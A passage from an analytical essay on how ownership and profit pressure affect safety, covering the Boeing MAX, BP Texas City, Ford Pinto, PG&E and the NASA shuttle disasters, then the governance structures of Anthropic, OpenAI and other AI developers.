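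Shareholders sued again and lost. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case in August because the board had discussed safety at every meeting and its new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The directors had heard about defective parts from the company that supplied about 70% of each MAX, debris left inside planes and work done out of order, as well as managers' plans to fix these problems. Zurn found no warning in these reports of continuing lawbreaking or serious harm to the company, and much of what they covered had no connection with the door plug.

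Yim, Cohen and Weiden argue in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the ruling makes directors harder to sue. Directors can now satisfy the oversight duty by hearing about problems and tracking efforts to fix them, even if manufacturing mistakes continue. The 2021 reforms protected the directors in court but didn't prevent the accident, though one accident isn't enough to show whether the reforms made Boeing safer.

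The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. In January 2021 Boeing reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a charge while a company keeps certain promises. The charge concerned the FAA's evaluation of the MAX. Boeing agreed to pay a penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation, and to improve its compliance with fraud laws. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, despite disagreeing with the request (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

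Civil cases continued in 2026. In July a federal appeals court ruled that investors can't sue Boeing as a single class over claims that it put profit before safety and overstated its commitment to safe planes before the door-plug accident (Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026)). In August a victim's widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court (Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026)). Passengers from the door-plug flight blame decisions at Boeing's former headquarters in Chicago and are seeking punitive damages, which go beyond compensating victims to punish the company (Law360's *Boeing Can't Avoid Punitives With HQ Move, Passengers Say*).

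In July, Boeing also reported a larger quarterly loss than expected. AFP's *Boeing reports loss on Air Force One but sees progress in turnaround* (2026) attributes it to $280 million of extra costs on two presidential planes, not to the MAX.

### Error, delegation and competition

Boeing's engineers may have misjudged the danger. After a test flight in June 2016, one of them asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the plane badly out of balance. This looks like an honest mistake by someone who expected pilots to cope. But Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, so it kept information from regulators and pilots who might have objected, which made such mistakes harder to correct.

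Maintenance and pilots' decisions also contributed to the Lion Air crash. A mechanic had fitted a faulty refurbished sensor, and the previous crew had left an incomplete record of the problems on their flight. But the Ethiopian plane had no known technical problems before its last flight, so the airlines' mistakes can't explain both crashes.

Another explanation is that the FAA let Boeing check too much of its own work. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, while Boeing still pays them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second test and didn't report it to the FAA. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. Delegation helps explain why the flaw survived, but not why Boeing's employees wanted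 MCAS to attract less attention. It could also weaken the checks on a manufacturer with any kind of owner.

The FAA, which has no shareholders, also made a grave misjudgment. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Officials may have thought the risk was small over the few months they expected the fix to take.

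Boeing would have faced competitive pressure under any owner. A state-owned Boeing would also have wanted to keep American Airlines as a customer, and Airbus had itself put new engines on an old design. Competition explains why Boeing put new engines on the 737 and much of why it hurried. It also made cheap pilot training a selling point. But competition didn't force Boeing to use only one of the plane's two sensors or to withhold the test result. No similar planemaker with a different kind of owner faced the same choice, so the case can't show how much shareholders' interests contributed to Boeing's decisions.

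### Whether Boeing could have expected to gain

By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* gives a later figure of about $22.5 billion, or $65 million for each person killed. Simulator training would have cost Boeing far less. The table shows how likely a $22.5 billion disaster had to be for simulator training to be the cheaper choice, assuming the training would certainly have prevented it. The last two rows use the roughly 3,600 orders Boeing had when the FAA certified the MAX. The last row also uses the top of Moody's estimate of $12 million to $15 million profit per plane.

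| What simulator training might have cost Boeing | Amount | Chance of disaster above which accepting it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest's discount on 200 planes | $0.2 billion | 0.9% |
| Southwest's discount on 391 planes | $0.39 billion | 1.7% |
| The same discount on all 3,600 orders | $3.6 billion | 16% |
| A tenth of those orders lost, and the discount on the rest | $8.6 billion | 38% |

If training would have removed only half the risk, the percentages double. But if the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes was even roughly right, at least one more crash was almost certain unless Boeing fixed MCAS. No one who understood the risk would have accepted it to make money for shareholders. The FAA made its estimate only after the first crash, when the danger was much easier to see, but Boeing had known about the catastrophic simulator test since 2012.

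The decisions that led to the crashes were therefore a mistake even for shareholders, while DuPont's pollution was probably profitable. The mistake still had a commercial cause, because the people who saved money by avoiding training had a motive to believe that pilots didn't need it. Managers could also win praise for launching on time, years before anyone discovered the flaw.

Boeing's conduct after the first crash is harder to excuse. Its first bulletin to pilots, in November 2018, didn't name MCAS. In January 2019 it told the FAA that MCAS did not affect flight safety, and asked for the lightest level of training, which requires pilots only to read printed material. The FAA warned on March 1 that this training might not be enough, and the Ethiopian plane crashed nine days later.

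Higher damages might have persuaded DuPont to build its incinerator, but they would probably have had less effect on Boeing, which already stood to lose far more than it could save. The committee argues that Boeing should have been required to give the FAA the result of the ten-second test, and such a requirement would have helped more than higher damages.

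## Other industrial accidents, and accidents without shareholders

Boeing's records show a motive for playing down MCAS, but no budget cut that clearly led to the crashes. At BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, investigators could trace the effects of financial decisions much further, from an order to cut costs to the equipment and training that failed.

### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers restarted part of the refinery after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without draining any. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the control system showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower actually held 158 feet. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15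 contractors, who were working in and around temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent system.

BP had acquired the refinery by merging with Amoco, which had been cutting the refinery's budget for years. An internal BP analysis found that maintenance spending fell by 41% during the 1990s, and capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000. In 1999 BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% within two years. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe after so many earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut. Texas City's fixed costs fell by 23% in a single year, as its managers cut inspection and maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills. BP set a target of another 25% cut for 2005.

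Some of these savings bore directly on the accident. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator on which to practise a difficult start-up. Managers knew before the restart that the level gauge was faulty but didn't have it repaired. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, which burns escaping vapour safely, but BP chose a cheaper option. But money doesn't explain everything. The operators departed from the written procedure, and neither owner had investigated eight earlier releases from the same stack, though doing so would have cost little.

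BP's managers also had plenty of warning. An internal study in 2002, which London executives saw, reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" and recommended $235 million of extra maintenance spending. Two months later the head of refining told managers that the business was in a financial "crisis mode". In a 2003 presentation, Texas City's own managers attributed the site's "intolerable risk situation" to "Culture" and "Money".

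### The wrong measure of safety

BP could overlook these warnings partly because it measured safety by counting injuries, and Texas City's injury rate was very low. The injury rate is a poor measure of process safety, which means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions. In BP's bonus plan for the refinery, cost counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and in 2003–2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. Overdue inspections didn't affect anyone's bonus. This is close to the arrangement Holmstrom and Milgrom warned against.

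The same measure misdirected safety efforts. Managers blamed 90% of injuries on workers' unsafe acts. In 2004 the refinery recorded 48,000 observations of people at work, but few concerned the condition of the plant. Government inspectors also concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates. They found 301 wilful violations at Texas City only after the explosion, and BP paid a $21 million fine for them.

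BP then commissioned a panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its safety management rather than explain the accident. The panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries. CBS News quoted its finding that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of process safety. Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion* quotes the panel's further criticism that BP "tended to have a short-term focus" and gave refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining their responsibility for process safety.

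When the Chemical Safety Board's chair blamed the budget cuts for the accident, a BP spokesman agreed that it was preventable but said the company did not understand the basis for some of the board's comments (Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*).

BP's directors had told the chief executive to consider how the safety consequences of his actions would affect long-term shareholder value. They had also forbidden employees to replace the shareholders' attitude to risk with their own. The cuts may have been a mistake even for shareholders. The refinery spent $33 million less in 1999 than in 1998 on equipment for safe operation and legal compliance. If spending had stayed that much lower for six years, BP would have saved about $200 million, while the explosion cost it more than $1.5 billion. That cut was worthwhile for shareholders only if it raised the chance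 of such an explosion by less than about 13 percentage points. But BP's other cuts saved more, and nobody knows how much each one added to the risk.

In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded in 2011 that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely had saved BP and its contractors significant time and money, "whether purposeful or not". For instance, BP sent home a crew that could have tested the cement sealing the well. The commission's chief counsel had said he found no case of anyone consciously choosing money over safety, but the commission criticized BP for having no adequate way of checking whether a step that saved time was also safe. By 2018 the disaster had cost BP about $65 billion, so its shareholders can't have gained from it.

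### The Pinto memo

The most famous story of managers knowingly choosing money over lives is about the Ford Pinto, a small car that went into production in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had secretly crash-tested the car more than 40 times, and that the tank had ruptured in every unmodified car hit at over 25 miles per hour. It also printed part of a Ford memo that put a dollar value on burn deaths. In the popular version, the memo shows Ford deciding that paying the victims would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on a repair.

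The memo does contain a cost-benefit calculation. As reproduced in Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977), it values 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of $49.5 million. It puts the cost of preventing them at $11 per vehicle for 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million.

But the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo had little to do with the Pinto. Ford wrote it in 1973 for the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks. The rule concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and even the magazine's copy of the memo had a heading about a "Static Rollover Test". The figures covered every manufacturer's vehicles, and the $200,000 was the regulator's own estimate of what a death cost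 society, not a forecast of what Ford would pay in court.

The memo included the harm to everyone, as it should under the basic model of safety. Its weak point was the low value it placed on a life. The change would have been worthwhile at any value above about $690,000 per death. In their study of DuPont, Shapira and Zingales used $3.6 million (about $1.5 million in 1973 prices).

The best-known Pinto lawsuit was decided on other evidence. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Ford's tests had shown that the tank could fail at 21 miles per hour, and changes costing $15.30 a car would have made it safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour. A former Ford executive testified that top managers knew this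 and went ahead to save money. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

The court also cited a Ford report that came closer to the popular accusation than the famous memo did.

| | The famous memo (1973) | The report cited in court (1971) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | The federal regulator | Ford managers at a product review |
| Type of accident | Rollovers | Collisions |
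| Vehicles | All manufacturers' cars and light trucks | Many Ford models |
| Comparison | Cost of a new rule against society's losses | Cost of protecting fuel tanks sooner or later |
| Result | $137 million against $49.5 million | $10.9 million saved by waiting until 1976 |

The 1971 report recommended postponing a protective layer or lining for the tank, which would cost $4 or $8 a car, in the hope that a stronger rear structure would make it unnecessary. No rule yet required it. An appeal court has to view the evidence in the winners' favour, so its account isn't neutral. For example, the judges wrote that no other American car had such a flimsy bumper. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws heavily on Schwartz, points out that a prosecution witness in a later criminal trial thought the bumpers of three rival cars were about as bad.

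The number of victims was also exaggerated. Mother Jones put the deaths at 500 or more, while federal investigators counted 27 in rear-end fires by 1977. According to figures Danley takes from Schwartz, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, against 7.3 for small cars in general. In rear-end crashes with fire, its death rate was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. Ford had apparently saved money by not fixing a weakness it knew about, in a car that was otherwise about as dangerous as its rivals. The myth rests instead on a single sheet of figures that is easy to understand but concerns a different subject.

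### When the damages approach what a company owns

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a shareholder-owned utility in northern California, did face damages on the scale that the judgment-proof model describes. In November 2018 a worn hook on one of its old transmission lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In January 2019 PG&E filed for bankruptcy because it expected more than $30 billion in claims from this and earlier fires. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

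California law already made utilities pay for property their equipment burned, even if they hadn't been negligent, but PG&E still didn't replace the hook in time. A federal judge supervising the company after an earlier criminal conviction complained that it had paid out $4.5 billion in dividends while falling behind on clearing trees near its lines.

The losses fell on several groups. Shareholders kept their shares, but the price fell from about $70 before the 2017 fires to about $9 when the company left bankruptcy in 2020. Insurers accepted $11 billion for claims they valued at nearly twice as much. PG&E promised individual victims $13.5 billion through a trust, but half of that was in PG&E shares, and for years the trust could pay only part of each claim it approved. Customers also had to contribute, through a charge on their bills, to a new state fund for future fires.

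PG&E said when it filed for bankruptcy that its assets exceeded its debts, so it may not have been strictly judgment-proof. The victims still had to wait for compensation, and the amount then depended partly on the share price of the company that had burned their homes. Because the victims' trust held shares, it also had an interest in PG&E's profits.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA has no shareholders, but it lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts in accidents that closely resemble Texas City. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, because the rubber rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's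 managers withdrew it, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA had come to accept this risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that the rules had let them accept more danger a little at a time. She had initially suspected that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

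The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings, but in 1981 engineers found that gas had burned one on the shuttle's second flight. They tested how much damage a ring could survive, found a margin of safety, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. By 1986 engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was dangerous, when it should have been enough to show that nobody had proved it safe.

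In Vaughan's account, money and deadlines mattered, but people at NASA were so used to the pressure that they didn't see themselves as trading safety for speed. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising frequent, cheap flights. It planned 24 a year by 1990 but managed only nine in 1985. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission on the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers often put it near 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost.

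Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better than the final evening, when engineers objected openly and their managers overruled them. Thiokol did have shareholders and was negotiating a new contract with NASA. The presidential commission found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". The desire for profit played some part even in a public agency's launch decision, but most of the pressure came from NASA.

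NASA repeated the pattern with Columbia. Foam insulation had broken off the fuel tank on many flights, although the design rules forbade it, and managers came to treat the damage as routine repair work. In January 2003 a piece hit Columbia's left wing about a minute after launch. Engineers asked three times for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. On February 1 the damaged wing failed as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

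The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade. NASA was also racing to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date, much like the clock in Boeing's conference room. The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure contributed to the accident as much as the foam strike did. The Chemical Safety Board modelled its Texas City inquiry on the Columbia investigation. It quotes the Columbia board's warning that investigators often blame a broken part and the person nearest to it, and that the organization then replaces both and wrongly believes it has solved the problem.

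These accidents show that an organization can neglect safety even when it has no investors seeking a profit. Congress and the White House can also set deadlines and cut budgets, and a manager who answers to them may respond much as a refinery manager responds to company headquarters in London. If a public agency had run the Texas City refinery, the 15 contractors might still have died.

NASA lost its own crews and vehicles in the shuttle accidents, so it gained nothing from the danger once a shuttle failed, whereas DuPont saved money while its neighbours bore the harm. But an organization without shareholders can also benefit while outsiders are harmed. The US government kept quiet for decades about radioactive iodine that its Hanford plutonium works had released over nearby farms in the 1940s and 1950s. Its motive was military secrecy, which suggests that an organization may conceal harm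 to outsiders for any goal it values highly enough. Profit is one such goal, and a much more common one than military secrecy.

### What case histories can and cannot establish

Unlike an injury log, internal records can show how a decision led to an accident, what people knew beforehand, and in what order things happened. At Texas City, they connect BP's rejection of a proposed flare to the stack that later sprayed fuel into the air. They also show that London executives had read about the danger nearly three years earlier, and that many of the cuts came before BP owned the refinery, so the merger can't be the whole cause.

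As with DuPont, such records can't show how often companies make the same choice, because companies that heed a warning and have no accident are rarely written about. Suppose 1,000 refineries receive a serious warning, and 800 of them heed it. Over the next ten years, 5% of the 200 that ignored it explode (ten refineries), as do 0.5% of those that heeded it (four). Someone who studied only the 14 that exploded would find that 71% had ignored the warning, though only 20% of all 1,000 did.

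The manager who refused BP's full 25% cut shows how such decisions go unnoticed. Outsiders know about him only because a different refinery exploded and investigators asked how others had responded to the same order. Even if he prevented an accident, no one can prove it.

Hindsight also makes warnings seem more predictive than they were. BP's auditors reviewed 35 safety audits from 2003 and found weak leadership or accountability in 28 business units, most of which never had a disaster like Texas City's. An audit that finds such weaknesses is therefore a poor predictor of an explosion, though it may still justify spending money on repairs. To estimate how often financial pressure leads to harm, researchers need records that organizations keep whether or not anything goes wrong, like those used in the statistical studies of injuries.

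## How AI developers are owned and controlled

At BP and Boeing, the managers who approved risky cost cuts answered to directors elected by shareholders. Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have given part of the power to elect directors to people who aren't supposed to profit from the company. Their charters and legal agreements determine who could refuse a profitable but unsafe step, and who could overrule that refusal.

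### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. In November 2026 it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on November 19. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) separates economic rights from voting rights, so the buyers got a claim on profits but very little influence.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
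|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A shares | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

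A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four founders who agree can decide almost anything put to a general shareholder vote. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that new share issues can't dilute the Class F share, and that it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but have most of the votes.

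This makes the takeover in Hart and Zingales's model of amoral drift nearly impossible, because a bidder can't win control by buying shares from the public. Even after the founders' share lapses, a bidder would face a board divided into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The charter's public benefit purpose also gives directors another reason to refuse a bid. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Twitter's directors couldn't have turned down Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 just because they distrusted him with a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

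### Three board seats or four

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

Accounts differ on how much of Anthropic's seven-member board the trust controls. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus to report that the trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three. Ortutay counts three directors that the trust elects directly and treats the seventh separately, because a board committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

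The two counts are compatible because the trust has the right to elect four directors but is guaranteed its choice for only three. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the special rule applies to one designated director of the trust's four. If the trust names that director, or tries to remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The founders can't fill the seat themselves.

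Ortutay expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent, but it exempts a company when one holder controls the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its directors, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's formal control thus helped a founder join the committee that can challenge the trust.

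The designated seat matters most when the other six directors are evenly split. If the founders' three directors want to release a profitable model and the trust's other three want to hold it back, the director in the designated seat decides. If the trust and the committee disagree about who should fill that seat, the employees choose. Most employees probably own shares that would lose value if the release were cancelled, though many may have joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI.

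A vacant board seat could also help the founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The trust therefore lacked the majority it had a legal right to appoint. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The seat was still vacant in late October.

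The prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. They can advise and replace directors, but a model might be on sale before they replaced anyone. The earlier charter did entitle the trust to advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

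It isn't clear that management has to take a release to the board. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the directors on such questions. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were both directors the trust had chosen, but the committee can't object to a release it doesn't know is planned.

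### Who can override the trust

A large enough majority of shareholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, according to lawyers who helped design it (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They defended this as a "failsafe" that protects shareholders if the trustees behave badly. Outsiders who pick their own successors and whose pay does not depend on the company's results could become incompetent or eccentric, and investors might refuse to put in money if nobody could ever remove them.

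The critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to the drawback of that failsafe. If shareholders can abolish the trust whenever it blocks something they badly want, its power may last only until the first serious disagreement. The trust's power therefore depends heavily on how large a majority is required and whose shares count towards it.

The company charter doesn't contain the override. In the version in force before the listing, loops found only one way to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one, and it required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several share classes. From this, loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*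 (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also complained about undisclosed terms.

The shareholder override may have changed with the listing. Stokel-Walker says the new structure would be very difficult to change because several parties would have to agree. If the override still exists and follows the general vote, no majority is possible without the founders' 50.1%. The founders could then protect the trust from impatient investors, but they would also need fewer allies than other shareholders to remove it. A two-thirds majority would require another 16.6 percentage points, or one third of the Class A votes, some of which the founders already own.

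### Partners without votes

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no general vote. Any influence they use comes from contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. By the time of the listing, Google had bought $10 billion of new shares, and another $10 billion of its financing was still available.

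Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 30, 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it can pay the first year's bills even if revenue is lower than expected. To pay later bills, it will need continued growth or new capital. Directors who want to hold back a lucrative model have to consider these payments, even though suppliers cannot vote them out.

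Zinner cautions that the existence of such contract rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. But Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose with debt, which suggests that fixed obligations could weaken safety even if no one asks a company to compromise on it.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

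The cap reduced the reward for an extreme gamble, but it made no difference to investors who expected to earn less than the maximum. They had the same reason as ordinary shareholders to want OpenAI to grow quickly. OpenAI gave employees a share in the profits, so they gained from growth too.

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and no investor could outvote it. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

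An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. Employees may also have supported him because they admired him or because the board explained itself badly. The crisis is therefore not clear evidence that profit defeated safety, but it showed that a board with undisputed legal control can still lose if the people it needs refuse to work for it.

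The episode also showed that directors may be unable to refuse a risky product because management hasn't told them about it. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### OpenAI after the 2025 conversion

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a more ordinary company structure that would have ended its nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, it said the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. Ordinary shares replaced the capped ones, so investors' gains are no longer limited.

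The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint and remove all of its directors, a stronger right than Anthropic's trust has. A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to stop a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation can balance its mission against shareholders' profits.

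The agreements also give an attorney general a way to enforce these promises, whereas the law on public benefit corporations relies on shareholders to sue. An attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's purpose, and doesn't lose money when a product launch is delayed.

Conflicts of interest weaken the foundation's powers. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to discipline themselves. The foundation also has a financial interest, since it receives 26 cents of every dollar the company pays out to shareholders. It can spend that money on good causes, which may make a profitable risk easier to justify. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

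OpenAI has kept some of its foundation's directors off the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But under OpenAI's rules, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release.

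Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, challenged its change of direction in court. He argued that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. In May 2026 a jury found against him because he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk also runs a competitor, so the public wouldn't necessarily have benefited if he had won.

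OpenAI filed confidentially for its own stock market listing in June 2026. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a prospectus before investors can read it. In November, Aprill still complained that outsiders could hardly judge how well OpenAI was governed, because it had to publish little.

### Founders with votes and no mission body

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX also train leading AI models, and their founders control the companies through shares with extra votes. None of the three has a trust or foundation that could replace directors who neglect safety.

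| Developer | Who can choose the directors | Separate body with a public mission |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust (four, one of them open to challenge) and the founders (three) | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | None |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | None |

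Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly so that a single company wouldn't control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. Google's 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay notes that the motto had no legal force.

SpaceX took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. xAI had started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it gave up that status by May 2024, and CNBC reported the change only in August 2025. A founder who controls the votes can drop a company's public mission if no other body has to agree.

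### What founder control changes

Founder control weakens the investor pressure that Stein described. In the earlier example, a manager who sells a tenth of her shares this year will skip a dollar of maintenance even if that costs the company $1.59 next year. Shareholders who never sell would want her to skip it only if the cost next year were $1.10 or less.

Anthropic's founders can't lose their company to a bidder, but they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A founder who gives away 4% of her shares this year and wants to maximize the gift's value would stop at $1.28. She is under some pressure, but much less than Stein's manager. Her own fortune matters too. At the offer price, her 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, and the fifth she keeps is worth about $4 billion.

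Investors seem willing to give up their votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies that listed with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. This suggests that Anthropic didn't have to pay investors much to accept its structure, but it doesn't prove that founder control raises returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes.

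Founders' use of this freedom depends on their own aims. In 2022 Meta's shares lost nearly two thirds of their value while Zuckerberg spent more than $10 billion on virtual reality, and shareholders couldn't remove him. He could also have resisted them over a costly safety measure. But the voting rules don't make either kind of spending more likely, and they give no vote to people harmed by Meta's products.

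Founder control also does not reduce the pressure from rivals. The model by Armstrong and colleagues implies that a founder who thinks her competitors are reckless may take as many risks to beat them as an investor would. The political scientist Sarah Kreps raised this worry with Ortutay, asking whether Anthropic and OpenAI will reconsider their restrictions on dangerous answers as less restricted Chinese models compete for customers.

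### Whether the structures can hold

The Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift offers a pessimistic assessment of Anthropic and OpenAI because employees and corporate partners can push a company towards profit without owning voting shares. OpenAI's crisis closely fits this argument. Anthropic's structure may even give employees a formal role in such a conflict, since they make the final decision on the disputed seventh director. McDonnell and Rozenshtein don't expect the public benefit corporation's legal form itself to restrain unwilling directors.

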